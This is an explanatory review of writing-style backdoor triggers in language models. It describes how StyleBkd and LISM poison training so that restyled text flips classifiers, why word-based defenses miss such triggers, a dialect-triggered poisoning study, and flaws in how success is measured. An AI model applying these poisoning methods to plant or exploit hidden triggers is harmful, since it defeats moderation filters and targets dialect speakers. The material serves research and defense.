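# Writing style as a hidden backdoor trigger in language models

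## How a writing style can act as a trigger

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner can use it for a long time without suspecting anything. Early backdoor research mostly studied image classifiers, where the trigger can be a small patch of pixels. The first attacks on text models used a word trigger, which is a fixed word, phrase or sentence that the attacker inserts into the input. Two research groups in China then tried a style trigger, which is a manner of writing such as biblical prose. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), from Tsinghua University, presented an attack called StyleBkd. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and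 colleagues, 2022), from Fudan University, presented LISM, short for Linguistic Style-Motivated backdoor attack.

### A filter that lets abuse through

Suppose a discussion site uses a classifier to block toxic comments. If the classifier has a backdoor, it still blocks ordinary abuse, but it labels an abusive comment "harmless" when the comment contains the trigger, and the site publishes it. Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) use this example in *T-Miner* to explain why text backdoors matter, because anyone who knows the trigger can flood the site with abusive comments.

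To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and labels them "harmless", the class they want for every triggered input. This class is the target label, and the altered examples are the poisoned samples. The classifier then trains on poisoned and normal samples together.

Two numbers measure how well this attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. Inputs already in the target class don't count, because a filter that labels a friendly comment harmless is correct. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to keep close to that of a model without the backdoor. Word triggers easily achieve a high ASR while preserving clean accuracy. Azizi and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets with trigger phrases of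 one to four words. Average ASRs were about 98% or more and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so testing such a model on ordinary text would not reveal the backdoor.

The training objective shows where the two numbers come from:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x^{*},y_t)\in D_p}\big[L(f(x^{*};\theta),y_t)\big]$$

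Here $f$ is the model and $\theta$ its parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from the label in the training data. $D_c$ holds the clean samples with their correct labels $y$, and $D_p$ holds the poisoned samples $x^{*}$ with the target label $y_t$. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2023) explains that minimizing the clean loss makes the model behave like an unpoisoned one, which hides the attack, and minimizing the poisoned loss makes the trigger work. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned loss counts relative to the clean loss. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu et al., 2022) gives a simpler version in which both losses count equally.

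The formula does not specify the trigger, so any change that turns $x$ into $x^{*}$ can serve as one if the model can learn to recognize it.

### From an inserted word to a rewritten sentence

A word trigger is the simplest such change. The attacker inserts a string such as "cf" or "mn", or a whole sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie", into the text. The insertion looks out of place and is easy for software to spot. A review containing "I really love cf this 3D movie", for example, would puzzle a human reader.

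An attacker using a style trigger rewrites the entire sentence rather than inserting anything into it. Qi and colleagues print a few of their poisoned movie reviews next to the originals. In one, "The jabs it employs are short, carefully placed and dead-center" becomes "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise". The target style was that of the Bible, which is hard to recognize in this sentence. It is more obvious in other samples, such as a review in which a "stunning lyrical work" becomes "a mighty work of the lord". The rewritten sentences share a tendency in wording and sentence structure, which the model has to learn to detect.

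The rewriting must preserve meaning. If putting an abusive comment into an older style also removes the insult, the filter is right to pass it. Attackers therefore depend on text style transfer, which automatically rewrites a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. Qi and colleagues used an existing system, STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), which Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) had built for other purposes and described in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*.

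One could train a rewriting model on pairs of sentences that say the same thing in two styles, but for most styles such pairs do not exist, so STRAP creates them. Krishna and colleagues start with a body of text in one style, such as Shakespeare's, and run each sentence through a paraphrasing model, which tends to replace the distinctive wording with something neutral. They then train a second model, the inverse paraphraser, to recover each original sentence from its neutral version, which requires it to learn what distinguishes Shakespeare's style. They train a separate inverse paraphraser for every style.

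Rewriting a new sentence $s$ in style $j$ then takes two steps, first to neutral wording and then to the chosen style:

$$\bar{s}^{\,j}=f^{\,j}_{\text{inv}}\big(f_{\text{para}}(s)\big)$$

The first step, paraphrasing, seems to remove a sentence's original style. Krishna and colleagues plotted how a style classifier represents sentences from their collection of 11 styles. The original sentences formed separate clusters by style, and the clusters disappeared after paraphrasing. They also had good reason to worry that style transfer changes meaning, because human judges accepted fewer than a quarter of the sentences from two earlier systems as paraphrases of the input.

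STRAP improved on that, but the approach still assumes that style can be separated from content. The STRAP paper "loosely" defines style as common patterns of word choice and syntax that are distinct from content, and it acknowledges that some linguists regard style and meaning as inseparable. The "work of the lord" sentence suggests why, since a biblical style brings some biblical content with it.

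The attacker uses the style transfer model twice, first to make the poisoned samples and later, once the classifier is deployed, to rewrite each input the attacker wants misclassified. A style is a much vaguer signal than a trigger word such as "cf", so both groups added to the training objective to help the classifier learn it. Qi and colleagues added a side task, telling poisoned samples from normal ones, so that the model would not overlook the style. Pan and colleagues added terms that act on the model's internal representations. According to the survey by Cheng and colleagues, these terms pull the poisoned samples towards the target class and keep the different classes apart.

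### Who trains the model

Only someone who controls the training can make additions of this kind. Attackers do not always have that control, which is easy to forget when comparing results.

The weaker attacker only poisons data, slipping altered examples into a dataset that other people collect and use. This attacker can't be sure the attack will work, because the victim chooses the model and the loss and may inspect the data first. The stronger attacker trains the model and releases it, for instance on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for free. People download such models because training their own takes money and skill. Azizi and colleagues add a third case, in which a company pays a contractor to train its model. This gives a malicious contractor much the same opportunity as releasing a model.

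StyleBkd and LISM add extra training terms, so they require the stronger attacker, who controls training. How much this control helps a style trigger has to be measured; in one test of StyleBkd, dropping the side task lowered the attack success rate by only about two and a half points. For the defender, the difference is large either way, because a data poisoner leaves evidence in the training set, while someone who downloads a finished model has only the model and perhaps a few ordinary sentences to try on it.

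Wrong labels can expose a data poisoning attack. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker rewrites an abusive comment in biblical prose and labels it "harmless". Anyone who reads that example attentively will notice the wrong label, even if the style doesn't make them suspicious. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only samples whose correct label is already the target label. The attacker rewrites friendly comments in biblical prose and leaves them marked "harmless", so every label is correct. The model can still learn to associate biblical prose with "harmless", and may later give that label to abusive comments written in the same style.

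This is a harder way to plant a backdoor, because the model can already predict the label from the friendly content and so relies less on the style, but it can still work. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) compares clean-label attacks on a sentiment classifier for movie reviews and lists four with an ASR above 80%. One uses the style of tweets as its trigger, and another uses a single attribute of that style, informal language with internet slang.

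### What the defenses of the time looked for

When the style attacks appeared, the best-known defenses for text all searched for suspicious words, either in the incoming text or in the model.

ONION checks incoming text. It comes from much the same Tsinghua group that later built StyleBkd. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the fact that an inserted trigger makes a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model (in their case GPT-2) finds a text improbable. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, then the suspicion score of that word is

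$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

ONION scores each word by how much more natural the sentence becomes without it, and deletes high-scoring words before the text reaches the classifier. In "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition", the word "mn" scores about 149. ONION also deletes some harmless words, such as "soccer" in an unpoisoned review, but these mistakes do little damage. In a test with rare-word triggers on movie reviews, it removed the trigger word from about three quarters of the poisoned inputs. The ASR was 18% on those inputs and 100% on the ones where the trigger word remained, no matter how many other words ONION had deleted.

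ONION works only on triggers that are conspicuous and can be removed in one piece, and a writing style is neither. No word sticks out in "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise", so ONION has nothing to delete. If it did delete a word, the rest of the sentence would still be in the trigger style. Qi and colleagues conceded in the ONION paper that the method would struggle against triggers that are not insertions. When the group tried it on StyleBkd a year later, the average ASR fell by less than one point.

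T-Miner checks a classifier for backdoors before it is deployed, without using any real text. Azizi and colleagues train a second model, the generator, to alter random strings of words just enough to change the classifier's prediction. They also train it to make the same alteration to every string, since a trigger phrase would work on any input. They then keep only the added words that flip the prediction for at least 60% of the test strings. Clean classifiers also have words that push most inputs towards one class, so the method flags a model only if some of the remaining words look like outliers in the classifier's last hidden layer. With word triggers, this separated backdoored from clean models with an average accuracy of 98.75%.

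T-Miner's weak point is its assumption that the trigger is a short phrase, which Azizi and colleagues say they expect to be one to four words long. Adding a few words to a random string does not turn it into biblical prose, so the search never activates the backdoor and T-Miner does not detect it.

Trigger inversion also looks for words that reliably flip the prediction, but by direct optimization. For each label $y$ in turn, the defender searches for the word sequence $t$ that does most to push ordinary sentences towards that label:

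$$\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x\oplus t;\theta),y)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means inserting $t$ into the sentence $x$. Since words are discrete, one cannot move "cat" slightly towards "mn" and see whether the loss improves. DBS, the method of Shen and colleagues, instead lets $t$ be a weighted mixture of all the words in the model's vocabulary and gradually forces the mixture to settle on real ones. The search returns a best sequence for every label whether or not the model has a backdoor, so detection depends on how low the loss gets. Shen and colleagues assume that in a backdoored model the loss will be far lower for the target label than for the others, and far lower than any loss the search finds in a clean model.

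*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, inverts a set of likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the exact trigger. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words.

The inversion formula inserts the same $t$ into every sentence, but a style trigger rewrites each input differently. Pan and colleagues designed LISM to have "almost no dependence on common words or phrases". If the triggered sentences share no word, inserting a word can't reproduce what the model learned to react to. The loss for the target label should then not drop below the losses for the other labels, so a backdoored model looks like a clean one.

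Searching for trigger words can still work in some cases, because style consists partly of word choice. Biblical prose often uses words like "thereof" and "lord", and if a model learned to react to one of them by itself, a word search could find it. The less of the trigger's effect any single word can reproduce, the less effective this defense is.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, tested whether common phrases alone could activate a related kind of backdoor, one triggered by sentence structure. The rewritten sentences often open with phrases like "when you" or "if you", which inversion could in principle find because they recur. But inserting "when you" flipped only 41% of inputs on average, and inserting both phrases flipped 63%. A defender typically tries candidate words on a small sample, where a phrase could by chance seem more effective than it is. Zeng and colleagues calculated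 that if a phrase works on 60% of 400 sentences, the probability that it works on at least 90% of a random draw of 20 is just 0.003. For style triggers, they found no frequent phrases.

Liu and colleagues had reported the opposite for sentence structure. In their tests PICCOLO scored around 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even against triggers that change from one input to the next. The calculation by Zeng and colleagues does not fully rebut this result, because PICCOLO was designed to handle words that have a low success rate on their own. Their stronger evidence is that they ran PICCOLO on the structure attack and found no notable sensitivity to the words it generated. Even if Liu and colleagues are right, their result may not extend to writing style. The two changing triggers they tested were sentence structures and a fixed scheme of synonym swaps ("almost" to "practically",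 "on" to "around"), and both leave recurring words in the text, which a paraphrase in biblical style need not do.

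## The attack experiments and their results

Pan and colleagues built LISM to get past these word-based defenses and presented it at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2022.

### LISM

Pan and colleagues wanted a high attack success rate and normal accuracy on clean inputs. They also wanted each rewritten sentence to keep most of its malicious meaning and contain almost nothing that a detection algorithm could treat as abnormal, and they wanted every sentence to get its own paraphrase, with hardly any words shared between the paraphrases. As with StyleBkd, the attacker controls the training.

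The LISM paper reports tests of the attack on five model architectures, three security-critical tasks and three trigger styles, and against three countermeasures. Its abstract says the evaluation "strongly validates the effectiveness and the stealthiness of LISM", but doesn't name the models, tasks or styles, or give the attack success rate, clean accuracy or separate results for each countermeasure. StyleBkd's figures can't be used instead, because the two attacks train the model differently. Zeng and colleagues cite the LISM paper as confirming that T-Miner fails to detect this kind of backdoor.

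Zeng and colleagues also rebuilt LISM to create backdoored models for testing their own detector. They used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and four datasets: two of reviews, one of toxic comments and one of news items. They used STRAP to rewrite text in the trigger styles, which were formal prose, song lyrics and poetry. For each combination of language model and dataset, they built 40 models with a style backdoor, or 320 in total.

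They looked closely at two BERT toxicity classifiers, one with a style backdoor and one without. The backdoored model confidently called restyled toxic comments harmless, while the other still classified most of them correctly. They needed the second model for comparison because restyling can also fool a model that has no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the trigger is not the main reason for the high ASR of such attacks. One pair of models can't settle that, but in this pair the backdoor did make the difference.

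The rebuilt attack did less well at preserving meaning. In one of the printed examples, a customer complains of paying a thousand dollars to learn that a dog's kidneys were failing. The restyled version reads "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". This is still a complaint, so a sentiment classifier should still label it negative, but it omits the thousand dollars and says that the dog dies. An attacker who only needs an insult to remain insulting can accept such changes, but someone who needs to convey a particular message, such as a spammer advertising a price, might not.

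### StyleBkd

In the StyleBkd paper, Qi and colleagues attacked three related classifiers: BERT (110 million parameters), DistilBERT (65 million) and ALBERT (11 million). They trained each model on three tasks. The attacker's target label was "positive" for SST-2, a set of short film reviews, "clean" for a hate speech dataset, and "world" for AG News, a set of news items sorted into four topics.

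The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the accuracy of the same model trained without a backdoor.

| Dataset | Model | ASR | ASR with ONION | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 94.70 | 94.59 | 88.58 | 91.71 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 97.79 | 97.68 | 85.83 | 88.08 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 94.04 | 94.49 | 87.37 | 90.06 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 90.67 | 89.22 | 89.89 | 92.35 |
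| Hate speech | ALBERT | 94.02 | 94.02 | 88.34 | 90.55 |
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | 90.22 | 84.08 | 89.14 | 92.50 |
| AG News | BERT | 97.64 | 97.27 | 90.76 | 91.23 |
| AG News | ALBERT | 95.16 | 95.02 | 90.08 | 90.99 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 97.96 | 97.91 | 89.58 | 91.28 |

Without a defense, the style trigger's attack success rate is above 90% in every test. Qi and colleagues tested two word triggers for comparison, rare words and a fixed sentence, and both reached at least 99.6% in every test. As they expected, the style trigger is weaker than the word triggers without a defense.

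The style trigger also lowers clean accuracy more, by an average of about 2.1 percentage points over the nine combinations, compared with 0.5 for rare words and 0.2 for the fixed sentence. For BERT on the film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.71% to 88.58%, which is about 57 extra mistakes on 1,821 test reviews. Someone with a clean model to compare against might notice the drop, but someone who had just downloaded the backdoored model would have no reason to expect more than its accuracy of nearly 89%.

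The style trigger outperforms the rare-word trigger once ONION filters the input. On the film reviews with BERT, ONION cut the rare-word trigger's success rate from 100% to 24.56%, while the style trigger's barely changed, from 94.70% to 94.59%. ONION also lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy by about two points.

The gap between the style trigger and the rare-word trigger was smaller on news. With ONION applied, the rare-word trigger still had an ASR of 53% to 72% on news, compared with 7% to 8% on hate speech. News items in this dataset are about twice as long as the other texts, so perhaps one odd word changes their perplexity less and is harder for ONION to detect. The style trigger kept a clear advantage on news, with an ASR above 95% on all three models, but the film review results alone would overstate how well ONION defends against word triggers.

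Hate speech was the hardest task for the style trigger. It gave the lowest ASR for each of the three models, and it was the only task on which ONION noticeably reduced ASR, from 90.22% to 84.08% on DistilBERT. Qi and colleagues saw a much larger dip on this dataset when they used restyling to fool models that had no backdoor. They guessed that hate speech contains particular abusive words that a paraphrase can't easily replace and that strongly influence the classifier's decision. If so, the same words would also hinder the backdoor. A filter for abusive comments seems to be a somewhat harder target than a classifier of film reviews, but an ASR of 90% is still a serious risk for the site that runs the filter.

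### Which styles worked

Qi and colleagues compared five styles with BERT on the film reviews. They first measured how well BERT learned to tell original reviews from STRAP's rewrites in each style. It was right 94.69% of the time for the Bible and 78.43% for tweets. The backdoor's ASR followed the same pattern, at 94.70% for the Bible and 72.30% for tweets. Tweets also gave the lowest clean accuracy of the five, so a style that the model recognizes poorly seems to be worse for the attacker on both measures.

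This pattern depends heavily on tweets. BERT recognized the other three styles (poetry, Shakespeare and song lyrics) about equally well, at around 93%, and their ASRs were all between 91% and 92%. Poetry was slightly easier to recognize than Shakespeare but worked slightly less well as a trigger. Results from five styles on one model and one dataset support the rough claim that a hard-to-recognize style makes a poor trigger, but not a finer ranking.

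A distinct style may work better as a trigger, but it also stands out more from the rest of the dataset, so people may notice it more easily. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) makes this point about the Bible style. Tweets would be much less conspicuous among informal film reviews, but they worked worst as a trigger.

### Which attack came first

Both groups describe their attack as a first. Qi and colleagues posted their paper on 14 October 2021, and it appeared that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They call their work the "first attempt" at adversarial and backdoor attacks based on text style transfer. Pan and colleagues presented LISM at a conference held on 10–12 August 2022. In the abstract on the conference site, they call it "the first hidden trigger backdoor attack which exploits implicit linguistic styles", but the version on their research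 group's page leaves out the word "first".

StyleBkd was published about ten months before LISM. Conference papers can spend a long time in review, so the dates don't show which group had the idea first, and the two may well have worked independently. LISM nevertheless became the usual reference for some later researchers, including Zeng and colleagues.

The papers also differ in scope. Pan and colleagues concentrated on backdoors and tried more architectures and countermeasures. Qi and colleagues used fewer models, and ONION was the only automatic defense in their StyleBkd experiments, but they studied two kinds of attack. Half of their paper is about fooling ordinary models by restyling the input.

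### Small classifiers and machine-made styles

Together the two papers give good evidence that a classifier can learn a style as a trigger, and that deleting suspicious words doesn't stop the attack. But the setting is narrow. Qi and colleagues attacked models with at most 110 million parameters, on tasks with two to four labels, using only short English texts. The attacker picked the style after checking which one the model recognized best. A defender who tested a few such models against one filter would learn little about other filters.

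It is also unclear what the classifiers learned. In the StyleBkd experiments, STRAP generated both the poisoned training samples and the triggered test inputs, while the normal texts were unaltered human writing. Any pattern typical of STRAP's output, biblical or not, would therefore help a classifier tell the two apart. Models can learn such patterns. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier attack whose trigger is the difference between text from a language model and text from a person.

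The style itself must matter to some extent, because STRAP produced all five styles and tweets did much worse than the others. But the trigger may be partly "text that STRAP has rewritten". This makes no difference to an attacker who always uses STRAP, but it could matter a lot to a defender, who might find it easier to look for traces of a paraphrasing model than for an unknown style. Testing the backdoored models on biblical prose written by people would help separate the two explanations.

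### Dialect as a trigger

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, moved from classifiers to models that write replies. Their trigger was African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many people speak and write every day. Users who write in AAVE therefore set off the backdoor themselves, without anyone rewriting their text, and are also its victims, because they get the hostile replies.

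The researchers added a small number of poisoned samples to a public dataset of instructions and replies. Each sample paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with a toxic reply based on one of ten stereotypes about African Americans. They then fine-tuned four models on the mixture in the ordinary way, with no extra terms in the training objective. To measure the effect, they gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and Standard American English and scored the replies with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier.

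The table shows the toxicity scores for AAVE prompts, apparently as percentages. The first four rows use about 4,000 clean samples and the last three use 15,000.

| Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
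| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 35.1 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 20.0 |

In every model, at least one poisoning rate sharply raised toxicity on AAVE prompts, while replies to Standard English usually stayed much milder. At 5% poisoning, for instance, the larger Llama model scored 35.1 on AAVE prompts and 4.5 on Standard English ones. At the same rate, however, the smaller Llama model scored 11.5 on Standard English prompts, up from 0.3 before poisoning, so some of the toxicity had spread beyond the trigger.

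The results are also erratic. With the same 200 poisoned samples, the smaller Llama model scored 23.8 when trained on the small set and 66.1 when trained on the large one, while the larger Llama model's score fell from 35.1 to 2.4. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The scores for the small set (the 5% row) fit this conclusion, but those for the large set (the 1.31% row) contradict it. The researchers suggest that model size, context length and the way the trigger generalizes may interact. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the paper gives one score per setting and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. The Qwen scores are also hard to interpret because the model sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

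Detoxify mostly detects offensive wording, so Abbas and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o check the replies to AAVE prompts for stereotypes. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's replies at 5% poisoning. For Qwen and Mistral, the share stayed between 32% and 50% at every poisoning level tested. The paper gives no figure for these two models before poisoning, so it is hard to say how much of this the poisoning caused.

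The main result is also hard to interpret because the larger Llama model already scored 5.3 on AAVE and 0.8 on Standard English before any poisoning. Fine-tuning on toxic replies might have taught it a new trigger or weakened whatever was holding back an existing bias. Abbas and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for some of their results. When they asked for racist content, the clean Llama models refused, but the poisoned ones often complied at the first attempt and used slurs that did not occur in the poisoned samples. A comparison model trained on the same toxic replies with Standard English prompts would show how much the dialect in the training data contributed.

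*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that style triggers work in seven generative models, though less reliably with ordinary fine-tuning. *Poison with Style* reported that poisoned code models wrote code with one type of security flaw in 95% of cases when the trigger style was present.

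## Whether the success and stealth were measured well

The attack success rate counts every triggered input that gets the attacker's target label, whether or not the backdoor caused it. With a word trigger the cause is usually clear, because inserting "cf" into a bad review rarely changes a clean classifier's answer. A style trigger rewrites the whole sentence, and even a classifier without a backdoor may misclassify the new one. The rewriting may also turn a bad review into a good one, and the attack is then counted as a success even though "positive" is the correct label.

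### Subtracting a clean model's errors

Shen and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab (a different group from the one that built DBS) proposed a measure that allows for this. They take one model trained on clean data and one trained on partly poisoned data, and give both the same triggered inputs. The attack success rate difference (ASRD) is the gap between the two results:

$$\text{ASRD}=\big|\text{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\text{ASR}(f_c,T_p)\big|$$

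Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one and $T_p$ the set of triggered test inputs.

On negative film reviews rewritten in the Bible style, the poisoned BERT model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.70%, meaning it classified that share as positive. Shen and colleagues report that the clean model also classified 79.98% of them as positive. The difference between the two rates (ASRD) is therefore 14.72 points, or about 16% of the poisoned model's ASR. The table gives their results for BERT in percent, with two other kinds of trigger for comparison.

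| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | Film reviews | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Bible style | News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Rare word | Film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |

On these figures, the style trigger looks like a very weak backdoor, and on hate speech it is hardly a backdoor at all. Why the rewriting works may not matter to an attacker who only wants to get past a filter, but it matters to the defender, because removing the backdoor won't help if restyling alone is enough to get text through.

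A low ASRD can also mean that the backdoor had little room to raise the success rate. If the clean model already gives the target label to 80% of the restyled reviews, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. The tested backdoor added almost 15, but on hate speech it added only about one point out of a possible ten.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the clean model's errors. The first is that style transfer produces sentences unlike anything in the training data. Based on perplexity, they classify 21.1% of the film reviews restyled as poetry this way. Even if the clean model misclassified all of these, they would account for only about a quarter of its errors. The second explanation is that some rewrites change the correct label.

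The baseline also needs checking. All nine Bible-style results for poisoned models match those of Qi and colleagues to the second decimal place. Independent training runs would not normally agree so closely, so Shen and colleagues probably took these numbers from the earlier paper and tested only the clean models. Subtracting the baseline would still be valid if both sets of models were tested on the same rewritten sentences, which is possible because Qi and colleagues released their data. If the sentences differed, the subtraction would combine results from two different tests.

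### Fifty tries against a clean model

Qi and colleagues had already tested restyling on clean models. For each text, they generated rewrites in five styles until one changed the classifier's answer or they reached 50 tries. On film reviews, this succeeded against BERT in 91.47% of cases.

That seems to support Shen and colleagues, but it is not a baseline for the backdoor attacker, who gets only one rewrite in one style. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 tries would succeed about 92% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because some sentences are easier to flip than others, so the average chance per rewrite could be well above 5%, and the experiment doesn't show how far above.

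The experiment is more useful as an upper limit, because one rewrite cannot fool a model more often than 50 can. On news, up to 50 rewrites per item, including the Bible style, fooled BERT on only 58.36% of items. Shen and colleagues report that a single biblical rewrite led a clean BERT to label 83.27% of the items from other topics as "world". Those topics make up three quarters of the dataset, so one rewrite would have produced wrong answers on about 62% of all items, slightly more than in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The gap is small, and BERT got some of the 62% wrong before the rewriting, but the gap still suggests that the 83.27% baseline for the clean model is too high.

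### Rewrites that change the right answer

Style transfer can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) by changing what a sentence means. Suppose the target label is "positive" and the style transfer model turns one in five negative reviews into positive ones. A classifier that labels every rewritten review correctly would still produce an ASR of 20%.

The Bible-style rewrite that turned "lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord" started from a positive review, so it wouldn't count towards the ASR. But a similar change in meaning could reverse the verdict of a negative review. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* contains a milder example, in which a film described as "routine, harmless diversion and little else" becomes "Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones". The rewrite loses "little else", which carried most of the complaint.

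Qi and colleagues sampled 200 rewritten film reviews that had changed a clean model's answer, and asked three annotators whether each still had the sentiment of the original. By majority vote, 49.5% did. The model may have been right to change its answer on the rest. This figure doesn't apply to rewrites in general, because a rewrite that reverses the sentiment is especially likely to change the model's answer and so be included in the sample.

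In *BITE*, Yan, Gupta and Ren (2023) checked StyleBkd's rewrites without this selection and found that 80% of a sample of 60 restyled test reviews kept their original label. With so few reviews, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the disagreement also comes from the dataset. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, annotators agreed with the official label on only 92.9% of the unaltered reviews, many of which are fragments that are hard to judge. Still, changed meaning could plausibly account for an ASR of 10 to 20% on film reviews, but it could not account for one of 80%.

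ASRD removes most of this inflation without anyone having to read the rewrites, because the clean model also assigns the new label when a rewrite changes a review's sentiment. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) instead counts only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes the model's ordinary mistakes but not the errors introduced by rewriting, which are the larger worry for a style trigger.

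### Poisoning with correct labels

StyleBkd reached ASRs of over 90% with mislabeled poisoned samples and an attacker who controlled the training. Several later papers tried its style transfer in a clean-label attack, where the poisoned samples have correct labels and the attacker doesn't control the training. The table shows their results for the Bible style. "Selected" means that the attacker used a clean model to pick the most useful poisoned samples, which requires some knowledge of the victim's model.

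| Source | Model | Dataset | Poisoned share | Samples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | BERT | Film reviews | 1% | Not selected | 17.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | BERT | Film reviews | 5% | Not selected | 31.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | BERT | Hate speech | 1% | Not selected | 55.3% |
| Yan and colleagues | BERT | Emotions in tweets | 1% | Not selected | 20.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | BERT | Types of question | 1% | Not selected | 15.6% |
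| *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* | RoBERTa | Film reviews | 1% | Not selected | 19.1% |
| *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* | RoBERTa | Film reviews | 1% | Selected | 45.0% |
| *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* | RoBERTa | Film reviews | 5% | Selected | 66.5% |
| *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* | RoBERTa | News | 5% | Selected | 86.1% |
| *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* | RoBERTa | Age of blog authors | 5% | Selected | 90.1% |

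The attack on film reviews is much weaker when the poisoned samples are correctly labelled. At 1% poisoning, its attack success rate (ASR) is 17 to 19%, roughly what changes in meaning alone could produce, so there may be hardly any backdoor at that level. The ASR on tweets was even lower, at 11.7%. Poisoning more samples and choosing them better helps a great deal, but even together these changes leave the ASR on film reviews almost 30 points below StyleBkd's original result. However, clean accuracy barely changes, whereas the original attack lowered it by about three points on the same dataset.

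The results also depend heavily on the dataset. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the share of strategically chosen poisoned samples from 0.5% to 10%. On hate speech, StyleBkd's ASR rose from about 0% to 60% over that range. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, it was close to 100% with only 1 or 2% of the data poisoned. This may be because a long review contains more of the style for the model to recognize than a single sentence does.

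The 90.1% success rate for blogs probably overstates the trigger's effect. The clean classifier identifies the author's age group correctly only 55.2% of the time, so even without a trigger it presumably assigns many blogs by teenagers or older writers to the target group, people in their twenties. Those mistakes would count as successes too.

These weak attacks provide another check on Shen and colleagues' baseline. Clean-label poisoning teaches a model to associate biblical prose with "positive", so it should hardly make the model less likely to classify restyled negative reviews as positive. Yet Yan and colleagues' poisoned BERT classified only 17% of them as positive, while Shen and colleagues reported 80% for an unpoisoned BERT. Both groups used the same dataset and the same attack, so the difference is hard to explain. If a clean model's true rate is closer to 17%, the ASRD of StyleBkd's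 original attack on film reviews is about 78 points, not 15.

Estimates for hate speech vary more. Yan and colleagues measured 55.3% success at 1% poisoning, and the sample-selection paper found almost none at 0.5%. Both are far below the 89.55% that Shen and colleagues report for an unpoisoned model. The clean toxicity classifier examined by Zeng and colleagues still recognized most restyled toxic comments, which also suggests a lower baseline. Comparing with a clean model is still the right way to measure a style trigger, but the claim that most of StyleBkd's success is unrelated to the backdoor depends on numbers that later work doesn't support.

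### What human readers noticed

Measuring stealth raises a similar problem, because the result depends on who the judges are and what they are asked. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned film reviews with 160 normal ones. Three annotators judged whether a person had written each review or a machine had distorted it, and the majority vote determined its label.

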